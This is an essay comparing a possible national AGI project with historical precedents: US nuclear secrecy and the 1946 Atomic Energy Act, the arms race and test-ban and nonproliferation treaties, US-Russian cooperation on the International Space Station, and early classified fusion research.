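On August 1, 1946, seven weeks after Baruch offered to share atomic energy with the world, Truman signed a law that stopped Americans from sharing it with other countries, including Britain. Opponents of a government AI project expect similar secrecy to entrench rivalry. The project's secrecy would be imposed through classification, which limits information to people the government has cleared.

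Secrecy lost the United States a partner, misled its officials and kept critics out of important decisions. It probably didn't cause the arms race, which Stalin's bomb program and the quarrels over Europe would have produced anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually reached agreements, but these spread civilian nuclear technology, moved tests underground and restricted the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Neither side gave up its bombs or shared control of them.

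### The fight over who would run atomic energy

The War Department drafted the first bill on atomic research, and Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. The May-Johnson bill would have put the research under a part-time commission that could include serving military officers. May's committee heard witnesses for one day, October 9, and reopened the hearings only after scientists protested.

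Many scientists at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, wanted to exchange research freely again after the war, according to a history by Y-12, one of the plants there. Their colleagues in Chicago recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to help them fight the bill, according to the Nuclear Museum. About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby and give interviews. The historian Donald Strickland, quoted by the American Physical Society, called the movement "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history".

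Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that would create a civilian commission. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves objected to the substitute's weak security provisions, the small role it gave the military and its requirement that civilians keep custody of the bombs.

The scientists had won an early victory, but the campaign kept them busy while officials were deciding what to offer Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe report that a spy scandal and Baruch's appointment, both in early 1946, caught them unprepared. The fight also divided people who agreed about international control. Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that too much secrecy might start an arms race, but they testified for the May-Johnson bill, and Oppenheimer at first supported it too. In Congress, Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign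 policy, wanted the armed forces to have a formal voice, and some House Republicans wanted them to have a much stronger one.

Groves opposed the scientists on both domestic and international control of the bomb. He fought the McMahon bill, and he tried to get his own advisers appointed in place of the consultants who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Officers who thought civilians at home were taking the bomb away from them presumably had little desire to give it to the United Nations.

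In February 1946, the press reported that Soviet agents in Canada and the United States had sought atomic information. Groves may have leaked the story, although Zaidi and Dafoe say the source could also have been someone in the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves later played down how much the spies had achieved, but at the time the news strengthened those who wanted military control, and Truman refused to back a purely civilian system. Rumors that a congressional committee would investigate scientists at Oak Ridge made some of them less willing to campaign for international control.

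*Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear secrecy blog Restricted Data, follows the changes to McMahon's bill month by month. In April the Senate committee added a Military Liaison Committee and a severe secrecy clause. In June, while Baruch was presenting his plan, the House began adding more provisions, including FBI investigations of everyone with access to secret data. The House passed its version 265 to 79 on July 20.

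### What the law made secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 nationalized atomic energy in the everyday sense. A new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. Companies could work for the commission as contractors but could not own such plants.

The control of information went further than ownership. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of American secrecy rules, calls the act and its 1954 successor the only American statutes to set up a program for restricting information. McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology. Congress found that line hard to draw and restricted nearly everything. The final act defined "Restricted Data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or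 using that material for power.

Information that fit the definition was "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if no official had stamped it. The government could only decide whether to release it. Quist adds that this covered ideas that private people developed without government money or access. Anyone who passed Restricted Data to others intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

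A rule like this would be hard to apply to AI, because companies in many countries already know and publish so much about it. A government that tried would also face the difficulty Congress had with McMahon's draft. Much of the research that makes a model better at cyberattacks also makes it better at ordinary programming, so a cautious government would have a reason to classify research on both.

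The act also banned exchanges of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Like the Baruch Plan, it put control before sharing. Another section let a later treaty override any conflicting part of the act, so international control remained legally possible. But Congress had made sharing depend on a treaty that the Soviet Union was unlikely to sign, and had given up most of the small exchanges that might have built trust beforehand.

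### How Britain lost its share

The British started their own bomb project before the Americans did, then moved their scientists into the Manhattan Project. In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. But they kept their agreements secret from most American policymakers, including Truman. Zaidi and Dafoe say Truman ignored the arrangement when he found out.

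Congress therefore wrote the act without knowing what the United States had promised Britain. McMahon later said that senators would not have passed it in that form if they had seen the wartime agreement. Keeping the agreement secret from Congress had led to a law that kept nuclear information from Britain.

Some cooperation continued after the cutoff. Officials from the United States, Britain and Canada met in November 1947 to revise their common guide on what to declassify, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. In January 1948, Britain received limited technical information in return for giving up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. That right came from the Quebec Agreement, which Aschenbrenner takes as his model for sharing superintelligence with allies. The right lasted less than five years, and the United States negotiated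 its removal once it had the technology and Britain needed help.

Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb and tested it in October 1952. It might well have built one even without the American law, since ministers wanted a bomb for prestige and protection, but the law took away the main alternative. Congress restored close cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite.

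Meanwhile, secrecy had failed to keep the bomb's design from Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Fuchs's confession in 1950 gave Americans a new reason to keep Britain out of their nuclear program.

### Why officials expected a long monopoly

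Groves based his estimate of a twenty-year monopoly partly on uranium. An Anglo-American trust was buying ore around the world, and in December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 percent of world output. He treated the trust as a state secret and did not explain this part of his reasoning, so few people could tell him that the Soviet Union might find ore elsewhere. The Soviet Union did find ore in Central Asia and in the parts of Germany and Czechoslovakia within its reach.

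According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Bush, Conant and Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner than Groves did, but the Manhattan Project's rules against discussing work across departments kept them from pressing the point in 1944 and 1945. Later, the public trusted Groves more than his critics because people assumed he knew more secrets.

The same rules left the armed forces ignorant about their own atomic bombs. In January 1946, military planners drew up a war plan that needed 196 atomic bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities, when the United States had fewer than ten. None of the bases that were supposed to launch the attack had the pits for loading atomic bombs into aircraft. Truman had been negotiating from strength without knowing how few bombs there were, and he was visibly shocked when he found out in 1947.

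Three weeks after the Soviet test of August 29, 1949, a CIA memorandum that did not take the test into account still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The CIA's analysts were wrong mainly because the Soviet Union hid its program well. With less secrecy in Washington, better discussion among Americans would probably have produced a wider range of estimates.

### From 13 bombs to 12,298

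The American stockpile grew slowly at first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 13 weapons for 1947, 170 for 1949 and 12,298 for 1959. The U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014) continues the series to a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The Soviet figures below are outside estimates, because Moscow has published very little.

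| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) | American warheads for each Soviet one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 5 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 1.4 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 | 0.8 |

Countries had built more than 125,000 nuclear warheads by 2013, and the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia built 97 percent of them, according to Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013). The American stockpile has since shrunk considerably, to 3,748 warheads in September 2023 (U.S. Department of Energy, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency 2024*, 2024).

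The Soviet threat alone does not explain a 12-to-1 ratio. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, attributes the stockpile's growth to rivalry among the armed services, a belief that superiority would bring security, and "a hyperactive definition of deterrence". The rivalry is the most relevant to nationalization. In 1949 senior admirals told Congress that the air force's plan for an atomic blitz was immoral and would not win a war. They proposed that carrier aircraft drop atomic bombs on the Soviet army instead. Each service wanted a share of the new weapon, and building more was the easiest way to satisfy them all.

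Civilian control did little to prevent this. The scientists had defeated the May-Johnson bill, but the civilian commission produced the weapons the armed forces asked for, and during the 1950s presidents moved most of the finished bombs into military custody. A civilian agency in charge of AGI might have similar trouble if the Pentagon were its main customer.

World events also pushed production up. The United States had demobilized quickly after 1945 and, as Wu observes, tried to substitute the bomb for large numbers of troops. The Berlin blockade began in 1948 and the Korean War in 1950, and American military spending roughly tripled in three years. A more open atomic program would have faced these pressures too.

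### The panel that wanted to postpone the hydrogen bomb

The next step in the race was the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. In October 1949, the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program to build it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon, since existing methods could probably detect a test. Officials and scientists argued about whether to build the bomb almost entirely in secret, and on January 31, 1950, Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

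In April 1952 the State Department asked a panel of consultants on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Bush, for advice. As the first full test of a hydrogen bomb approached, the panel urged the government to postpone it at least until the next president could consider an agreement with the Soviet Union. Bush proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which would have needed no inspectors because the explosions were too big to hide. Neither side could have been confident of such a complicated weapon without testing it, so a test ban would have worked much like a ban on the bomb itself.

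Truman's government went ahead with the hydrogen bomb test on November 1, 1952, three days before the presidential election. The explosion destroyed the Pacific island of Elugelab and released about 10 megatons, roughly a fifth of the explosive power of the American stockpile that year. Secrecy about the design has lasted much longer than the American lead did. The National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department* (2015) describes a dispute over a book by Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the calculations for the test more than sixty years earlier.

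Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought Stalin would not have accepted a ban. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But Sakharov was describing Stalin's government, and Stalin died four months after the test. Postponing the test by half a year would have let Eisenhower make the offer to new Soviet leaders who were about to seek a truce in Korea. The panel's proposal may have been the best missed opportunity of the period, mainly because it required so little of either side. The United States already had 841 atomic weapons, so it could safely wait, and the Soviet Union would not have had to admit any inspectors.

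The government could then silence the panel's chairman, Oppenheimer, by taking away his security clearance. Officials suspended it in December 1953, and the commission voted the next June not to restore it. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. No company could have shut a critic out of the subject so completely, because a researcher who quarrels with one AI company today can join another.

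### Atoms for Peace and a new agency

The panel had more success with its advice on secrecy. In January 1953 it recommended that the government tell the American public more about the size and danger of the arms race. Eisenhower's staff spent months drafting speeches on this theme, which led to his address to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He revealed that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions. He also proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the nuclear powers would give uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity.

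Eisenhower's plan avoided the dispute that had defeated Baruch's, because countries could contribute without opening their weapons programs to inspectors. It also suited the United States, which was the stronger side. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the country could give two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. This is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim that strength makes a leader willing to share.

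The Soviet government could make the same calculation and was cool to the idea at first. Molotov warned the Americans that power reactors would also produce bomb material. The Soviet Union joined the talks on the agency's statute only after the United States made clear that it would go ahead without the Soviets. By then nobody expected the agency to hold a large part of either country's stockpile. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 both to help countries use nuclear technology and to inspect them, but it had no power over American or Soviet bombs. Between Eisenhower's speech and 1959, the American stockpile grew more than tenfold.

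The United States had to undo part of the 1946 law before it could share much. Congress did this in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, when the president wanted the change and industry stood to profit from it. The act let private companies own reactors and let the government exchange civilian information with other countries. In August 1955, scientists from more than 70 countries met in Geneva and compared reactor work that the United States and the Soviet Union had kept secret for years. Nationalization and secrecy had delayed this exchange by about eight years but had not prevented it.

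Sharing nuclear technology also carried risks. India produced the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor supplied by Canada with heavy water from the United States, both provided for peaceful purposes. Countries that share the benefits of AI would face a similar and probably worse problem, because a hospital and an army can use the same model.

### The test ban after Cuba

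The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was the first agreement to limit what the United States and the Soviet Union did with their own weapons. Those two countries and Britain promised to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground.

The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the main obstacle was inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so in early 1963 the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of seven suspicious events a year, but the Soviets offered three. The two sides solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, because each could detect the other kinds of test from outside the other's territory. American monitoring had begun with the secret program that picked up debris from the Soviet test of 1949, so a government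 weapons effort had also produced a tool for arms control.

The timing helps show what made the deal possible. The United States and Britain had offered almost the same partial ban in August 1962, but the Soviet Union turned it down and did not accept one until July 1963. American superiority had not changed much in those eleven months. But the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962, and by the following summer the Soviet Union was quarreling openly with China, which was building a bomb. Kennedy was worried about China too, and had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about acting together against its program, but Khrushchev was not interested.

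The Cuban missile crisis gives some support to the case for negotiating from strength, since Khrushchev withdrew his missiles partly because the United States had far more weapons that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach America. But Soviet leaders also resolved never to be in that position again, and by the estimates above their stockpile grew about sevenfold between 1960 and 1970. The American advantage may have helped to produce both a modest treaty and a large Soviet buildup.

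Military strength mattered more in Washington. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the United States was ahead and that a test ban would help it stay ahead, and the Senate approved the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty on the condition that the United States maintain a vigorous program of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. Kennedy agreed. The treaty reduced fallout, but the weapons kept improving, and most American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after it.

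### The Nonproliferation Treaty

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The main response was the Treaty on the Nonproliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections of their civilian programs. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested kept their bombs and promised only to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

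The two superpowers wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. The Soviet government mainly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, but the United States was considering a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles that West Germany and other allies would jointly control. Once the Americans gave up the fleet, the remaining negotiations became much easier, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts. To reach an agreement with its rival, the United States had to share less with its allies. The same conflict could arise over AI, since China might see an American project that included Japan and South Korea much as the Soviet Union saw the NATO fleet.

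The treaty has done well by its main measure, the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Nine have them now, far fewer than Kennedy feared. This is partly due to American power. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could do without bombs partly because the United States promised to defend them, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard when they explored weapons programs in the 1970s. The treaty did much worse on its promise of disarmament. The world's stockpiles kept growing, reaching more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s by Kristensen and Norris's count.

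### What American strength did and did not achieve

The United States had at least four times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the test ban, and more than twice as many in 1968. Numerical parity therefore explains these agreements no better than superiority does. By the time of both agreements, each country could destroy the other's cities, so extra American warheads no longer protected Americans. The two countries did not share this vulnerability in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and was beyond the reach of Soviet attack.

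Aschenbrenner is therefore half right about these precedents. The offer of peaceful benefits worked for countries with no bomb, partly because the countries making it were strong. But he has no nuclear precedent for asking China to accept American rules after losing the race. The Soviet Union never accepted such an offer. It kept its weapons and helped write the rules and enforce them on others. An AI treaty modeled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty would let China keep its own frontier AI and help write the rules.

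Zaidi and Dafoe think it possible that making AI more capable will never stop being useful. That would make such a treaty harder to reach, because the rivals might never settle into the uneasy balance that made the treaties of the 1960s possible.

### How much secrecy added to the Cold War

The order of events is the best argument against blaming American secrecy. Stalin had launched his crash program a year before the Atomic Energy Act, and he refused inspections for his own reasons. Most Americans also opposed sharing the bomb before the spy scandal. In a September 1945 survey, about 70 percent opposed giving other countries the secret, although 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

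Secrecy did the clearest damage where the Cold War did not justify it. The Soviet threat gave the United States a reason to work with Britain, but the law ended their partnership. The threat also made good estimates of Soviet progress important, but compartmentalizing information made them worse. The effect is less clear for the hydrogen bomb. An open debate might have led to the test ban the panel proposed, but a frightened public might equally have demanded the bomb sooner.

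Some kinds of secrecy helped negotiations. Kennedy ended the Cuban crisis partly by promising in private to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession he could hardly have announced at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe mention Nixon's approach to China as another case of leaders using secrecy to make an offer that a hostile public might have punished. But diplomats can keep a negotiation secret without classifying a whole field of science.

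Soviet secrecy probably did more to speed up the American buildup than American secrecy did. In the late 1950s American officials did not know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and some expected it to have hundreds within a few years. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but by then the United States had committed itself to a large missile force. A classified American AI project would leave Chinese officials similarly unsure of American progress, and they too would have to plan for the worst.

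## How did rival space programs come to share a station?

The first people in orbit rode rockets converted from nuclear missiles, and for most of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union competed in space much as they did in nuclear arms. Since November 2000, Americans and Russians have lived together on a space station that neither country can run alone.

The International Space Station (ISS) is the best precedent for nationalizing a technology first and sharing it later, because two government programs that began as rivals later pooled their hardware. But the American lead explains little of this. The United States won the race to the Moon in 1969, but that led to only one joint flight. The shared station came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when both programs were short of money. A space station also had little military value. A race for AGI would probably start with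 none of these conditions.

### One flight in 1975

When President Kennedy called for a Moon landing in 1961, he spoke of a worldwide battle between freedom and tyranny. According to NASA, by the mid-1970s the United States had won the Moon race with six landings, both countries had launched space stations, and relations had improved enough for a joint mission. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, signed a space agreement in May 1972, at the same summit as the ABM Treaty. In July 1975 an American Apollo craft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the two crews spent about two days visiting each other.

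Engineers had originally wanted the Apollo to visit a Soviet Salyut space station. According to a NASA timeline, in March 1972 the agency had to limit itself to one such flight so that the space shuttle would get enough money. In April the Soviets replaced the Salyut with the much smaller Soyuz, saying that a second docking port would be too expensive and difficult to add. The American official George Low thought this explanation was probably true, but he also suspected that the Soviets changed the plan because the United States would have no station for a Soviet craft to visit in return.

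After the Apollo-Soyuz flight, NASA moved the Houston staff who had worked on it to the shuttle. The US and Soviet governments agreed in May 1977 that a shuttle should visit a Salyut, but NASA announced in September 1978 that the talks had ended while Washington reviewed its policy. *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)* (2023), a history of the missions that never flew, reports that the State Department advised dropping the idea altogether after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Ending the cooperation did almost no harm to either program because neither depended on the other.

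### Two stations that neither country could afford

In January 1984, President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently occupied station within a decade and invited other countries to join. Japan, Canada and nine European countries signed up in 1988, promising $8 billion in hardware at their own expense. The station, which NASA named Freedom, was therefore international from early on, but its partners were all allies, which made sharing easier than it would have been with a rival.

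Freedom's costs soon rose well past NASA's first estimate. *Space Stations*, a briefing for Congress (Smith, 2006), says NASA first expected to build the station for $8 billion. By 1993 Congress had provided $11.4 billion, and NASA had spent most of it designing and redesigning the station, but no part of the station was in orbit. NASA's estimate for building Freedom and running it for 30 years had reached $90 billion.

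The Soviet Union had meanwhile kept crews on its Mir station almost continuously and planned a successor, Mir-2. Russia inherited the plan in 1991 without the money to carry it out. But it had hardware, including the core module that later became the shared station's living quarters, and more experience with long spaceflights than any other country.

On June 23, 1993, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to continue with a smaller American station. The chairman of the science committee had expected to win by about 20 votes. The Los Angeles Times (1993) attributed the close result to a mood of budget cutting and the arrival of 114 new members. The one-vote margin slightly exaggerates the danger to the station, because five days later the House voted 220 to 196 against an amendment to cut off its funding, according to AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF*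 (1993). Still, supporters clearly needed a stronger argument for the station than its scientific value.

### What Washington wanted from Russia

Vice President Al Gore announced on September 2, 1993, that Russia would join the space station program. The decision seems to have come before NASA's engineers could plan for it. Five days later, they produced a cheaper design that would have used some Russian hardware but did not include Russia as a partner.

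The main motive was probably to limit the spread of missile technology. Russia had agreed to sell India advanced rocket engines and the knowledge of how to make them. The United States did not mind India having the engines but objected to Russia sharing the know-how, which could also help a country build long-range missiles. Russia said that changing the contract would cost it $400 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, Gore announced at the same time that Russia would follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to restrict such sales, and the United States agreed to pay Russia $400 million for cooperation on the station. That amount was almost certainly chosen to match the loss Russia had claimed.

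American officials also wanted to support Russia's new government and to keep Russian rocket engineers in peaceful jobs, so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran. They told Congress that Russian help would save the United States $4 billion, a figure they soon cut to $2 billion. Congress's auditors concluded in 1994 that Russian participation would cost NASA $1.8 billion, which would use up nearly all the savings. So money was a better reason for Russia to join than for the United States to invite it, although the promise of savings probably helped the plan in Congress.

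The two countries began with joint missions on Mir, which were less risky than a joint station. Between 1995 and 1998, seven Americans lived on Mir for months at a time, and nine shuttle flights docked there. NASA raised its payment to $473 million, about $323 million of it for this phase. Two emergencies on Mir in 1997 threatened the crew's lives, and NASA had to decide whether to keep sending people. A NASA history attributes the program's success partly to the heads of the two agencies, who kept supporting it despite heavy outside political pressure.

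Russia wanted more than a junior role. In 1995 it proposed building the new station onto Mir, which would have put the station largely under Russian control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Call to Use Mir for Space Station Threatens Joint Project*, NASA insisted that Americans lead the project and control it from Houston.

### Who owns and controls the station

In January 1998, the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries signed an agreement that largely gave NASA what it wanted. The text, a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), gives nobody ownership of the whole station. The agreement's main terms are as follows.

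- Each partner owns the parts it provides, and keeps legal control over them and over its own citizens aboard.
- The United States has the "lead role". NASA manages the program overall and sets the general safety requirements, while each partner manages its own part.
- The partners aim for consensus. Separate memoranda between the space agencies cover what happens if they cannot reach it.
- Partners earn the right to use the station by contributing to it, and can barter or sell their share.
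- Each partner decides whether a proposed use of its own modules is peaceful.
- A country outside the partnership can use the station only if every partner agrees.

The partners mostly pay for their own contributions and trade services instead of cash. Europe, for example, built two connecting modules for NASA in return for shuttle launches. The payments to Russia are the main exception.

This arrangement protected the United States' freedom to act better than it protected the junior partners' interests. The agreement is a treaty for every country except the United States, where it is an executive agreement that the Senate never voted on. When costs rose by almost $5 billion in 2001, NASA proposed to postpone the crew quarters and lifeboat that would have let more people live and do research on the station. The European and Canadian space agencies protested that the United States was breaking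 its commitments, and Europe held back 60 percent of its new funding until NASA confirmed it would honor those commitments. In 2005, NASA decided it no longer needed a centrifuge that Japan was building for it. Belfield's proposed AI partnership, in which Washington would consult its allies and then decide, would leave them in a similar position.

### How each side came to need the other

Congress said in 1993 that Russian participation should "enhance and not enable" the station, meaning that the station should be able to work without Russia. But the station NASA built relied on Russia. Russian Progress cargo ships pushed it back up as it slowly lost height, Russian Soyuz capsules served as its lifeboats, and the Russian Zvezda module housed the crew. *Space Stations* (Smith, 2001), an earlier edition of the same briefing, adds that the station even used the same orbit as Russian stations,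 so that Russian rockets could reach it.

NASA had the Naval Research Laboratory build a backup module in case Zvezda was delayed further or failed at launch, and it also planned an American propulsion system. Zvezda launched successfully in 2000, more than two years late, and NASA put the backup module into storage. It canceled the propulsion system in 2001 to save money. NASA had the technical ability to do without Russia but found that too expensive.

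Russia's position was no better. It had received about $800 million from NASA by the end of 2000 and was selling whatever it could. NASA had planned to spend $65 million on one Soyuz until it learned that Russia was offering an American investor a Soyuz, two Progress ships and 45 days of research time on Mir for $20 million.

Dependence on Russia led the United States to weaken the nonproliferation policy that had brought Russia into the station. In 2000, Congress barred NASA from making most payments to Russia for the station unless Russia stopped missile technology from reaching Iran. But after the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA grounded the other shuttles, and Americans could reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft. Russia's obligation to carry them for free was due to run out in 2006, so Congress changed the law in November 2005 to let NASA pay. Between the last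 shuttle flight in 2011 and SpaceX's first crewed flight in 2020, NASA relied entirely on seats bought from Russia to send its astronauts to the station.

### Why China stayed outside

China was never a partner. A Chinese vice minister said in 2007 that the country hoped to join, but the rules gave every partner, including the United States, a veto over outside users.

Congress further restricted cooperation with China in April 2011. Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to a spending law barring the agency from using its money to work directly with China or host official Chinese visitors unless Congress specifically allowed it. Wolf objected to China's human rights record, its spying, and its military's role in its space program. Congress has renewed the clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, many times. Later versions let NASA make exceptions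 if it certifies that no sensitive technology will leak, and the law doesn't cover meetings that involve many countries.

China launched a small test station five months after the first Wolf Amendment and has had crews on a larger one, Tiangong, since 2021. Chinese leaders had already approved a program leading to a station in 1992, so exclusion did not cause this. But by excluding China, the United States gave up a chance to make the two programs depend on each other, and China now invites foreign astronauts to its own station.

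Washington treated Russia and China differently in large part because of what each could learn from the United States. Russia already knew how to build a space station, in some ways better than the Americans did, so working together gave away little. American legislators expected that if China joined, technology would flow mostly from the United States to China. The leader in an AGI race would have the same objection to admitting a rival that was behind, and the objection would be stronger if the lead were larger.

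### War in Ukraine and leaks in orbit

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested cooperation in space more severely than the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had in 1979. The head of Roscosmos, Russia's space agency, asked on Twitter who would keep the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington ended cooperation. Within weeks, the European Space Agency suspended its work with Russia on a Mars rover. Yet that July, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to keep carrying each other's crews without payment. The simplest explanation is that nobody could safely separate the two halves of the station, whereas Europe could do without a Russian-launched rover.

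The American and Russian sides remain hard to separate. At least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to operate the connected segments, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). That also forces each agency to live with the other's judgment about danger. Air has been leaking from a tunnel on Zvezda since at least 2019, at a rate of about a pound a day by June 2026. When Roscosmos announced a major repair on June 5, NASA ordered its astronauts to shelter in a docked SpaceX capsule, then let them out when the Russians decided only to take measurements. Billings (2026), in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks*, quotes an astrophysicist who thought that the crew were probably in no immediate danger but that a crack could suddenly grow and destroy the station. NASA and Roscosmos still disagree about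 how serious the leaks are.

Despite the disagreement, Russia agreed in July to operate the station through 2030, two years longer than it had previously promised. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reported that the two sides had planned to wind down flights late in 2030 and had discussed shared technical standards for their future stations. Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026) reported that by October the partners were discussing operating the station until 2032, according to Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, who said Russia would still start launching its own station in 2028. The two countries have kept cooperating on the station even though the friendly relations that led to it have ended, but their partnership may not continue after the station is retired.

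### What a race for AGI would have in common with this

The Soviet collapse in 1991 changed the rival's government and its aims, but the American lead in space did not cause that collapse. This weakens the argument that someone who favors negotiating from strength could make by citing the station as a case of a victor sharing generously. If Washington kept the promise of noninterference that Aschenbrenner would offer China, it would be sharing AGI with the same government it had just raced against.

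Cost doesn't currently push governments to share frontier AI either, because private investors are paying for it. NASA's station, by contrast, depended on funding from Congress and survived by one vote. Clusters might eventually become so expensive that governments want to share the cost, as they did for the ITER fusion reactor. But governments that expected AGI to decide wars would probably pay the full cost themselves.

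The worry about unemployed engineers is the condition most likely to recur with AI. An agreement that closed or slowed the leading labs would leave many researchers looking for work, and a joint project could employ them under supervision. That would be a reason to include a shared lab in an agreement, but it would give neither country much reason to sign the agreement.

Mutual dependence would be harder to reproduce in a joint AI project. Russia can do little on its own with a module that is bolted to an American one in orbit, but a partner that left an AI project could take a copy of the weights. To prevent that, the project would have to keep the weights on hardware that no single country controlled, or use chips that needed several countries' approval to run, as in the mechanism Belfield describes.

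The greatest difference between the space station and an AGI project is military. The American armed forces planned a crewed spy station in the 1960s, but the government canceled it in 1969, partly because uncrewed satellites could do the job. Those satellites stayed in a separate secret program, which the United States never offered to share with Russia. NASA could give Russia a large role in the station because the American civilian space program was already separate from the military one. An AGI project would have trouble separating the two, since the same model could design medicines and break into an enemy's networks.

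## How did secret national fusion programs lead to ITER?

Fusion researchers try to generate electricity from the reaction that powers the sun, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. Governments initially classified the research because the same reaction drives the hydrogen bomb, and because a fusion reactor could have made material for nuclear weapons.

The United States, Russia, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India are jointly building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. In one way ITER is a better precedent for sharing AI than the space station, because the United States and the Soviet Union began designing ITER together while they were still rivals. But they had declassified this kind of fusion research 30 years earlier, when it was going badly, and they kept secret the branch closest to weapons.

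### Secret programs with little to hide

Soviet officials approved fusion research in 1951 mainly as a way to make bomb material. Andrei Sakharov calculated that a reactor of his design could produce up to 100 grams a day of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in hydrogen bombs. According to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001), secrecy was so strict that even top secret reports used code words, such as "goo" for plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. One leading theorist lost his job in 1952 because he knew somebody who had emigrated.

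The American program began the same year. Its managers thought they could find out in three or four years, for about $1 million, whether a magnetic field could hold a hot plasma in place, according to *Starpower* (1987), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. They were much too optimistic. The machines of the 1950s reached about a hundredth of the temperature a reactor would need, and the plasma kept escaping.

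Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear program, decided to open up its fusion research at a time when the research was making no progress. In 1955 he organized a classified conference at which two of the program's leaders described the work to a wider group of Soviet scientists. In April 1956 he accompanied the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to Britain and lectured on the research to about 300 physicists at Harwell, the center of British nuclear research. He presented equations, photographs and results that his team could not explain. His audience found that the Soviets had been taking much the same approach as they had.

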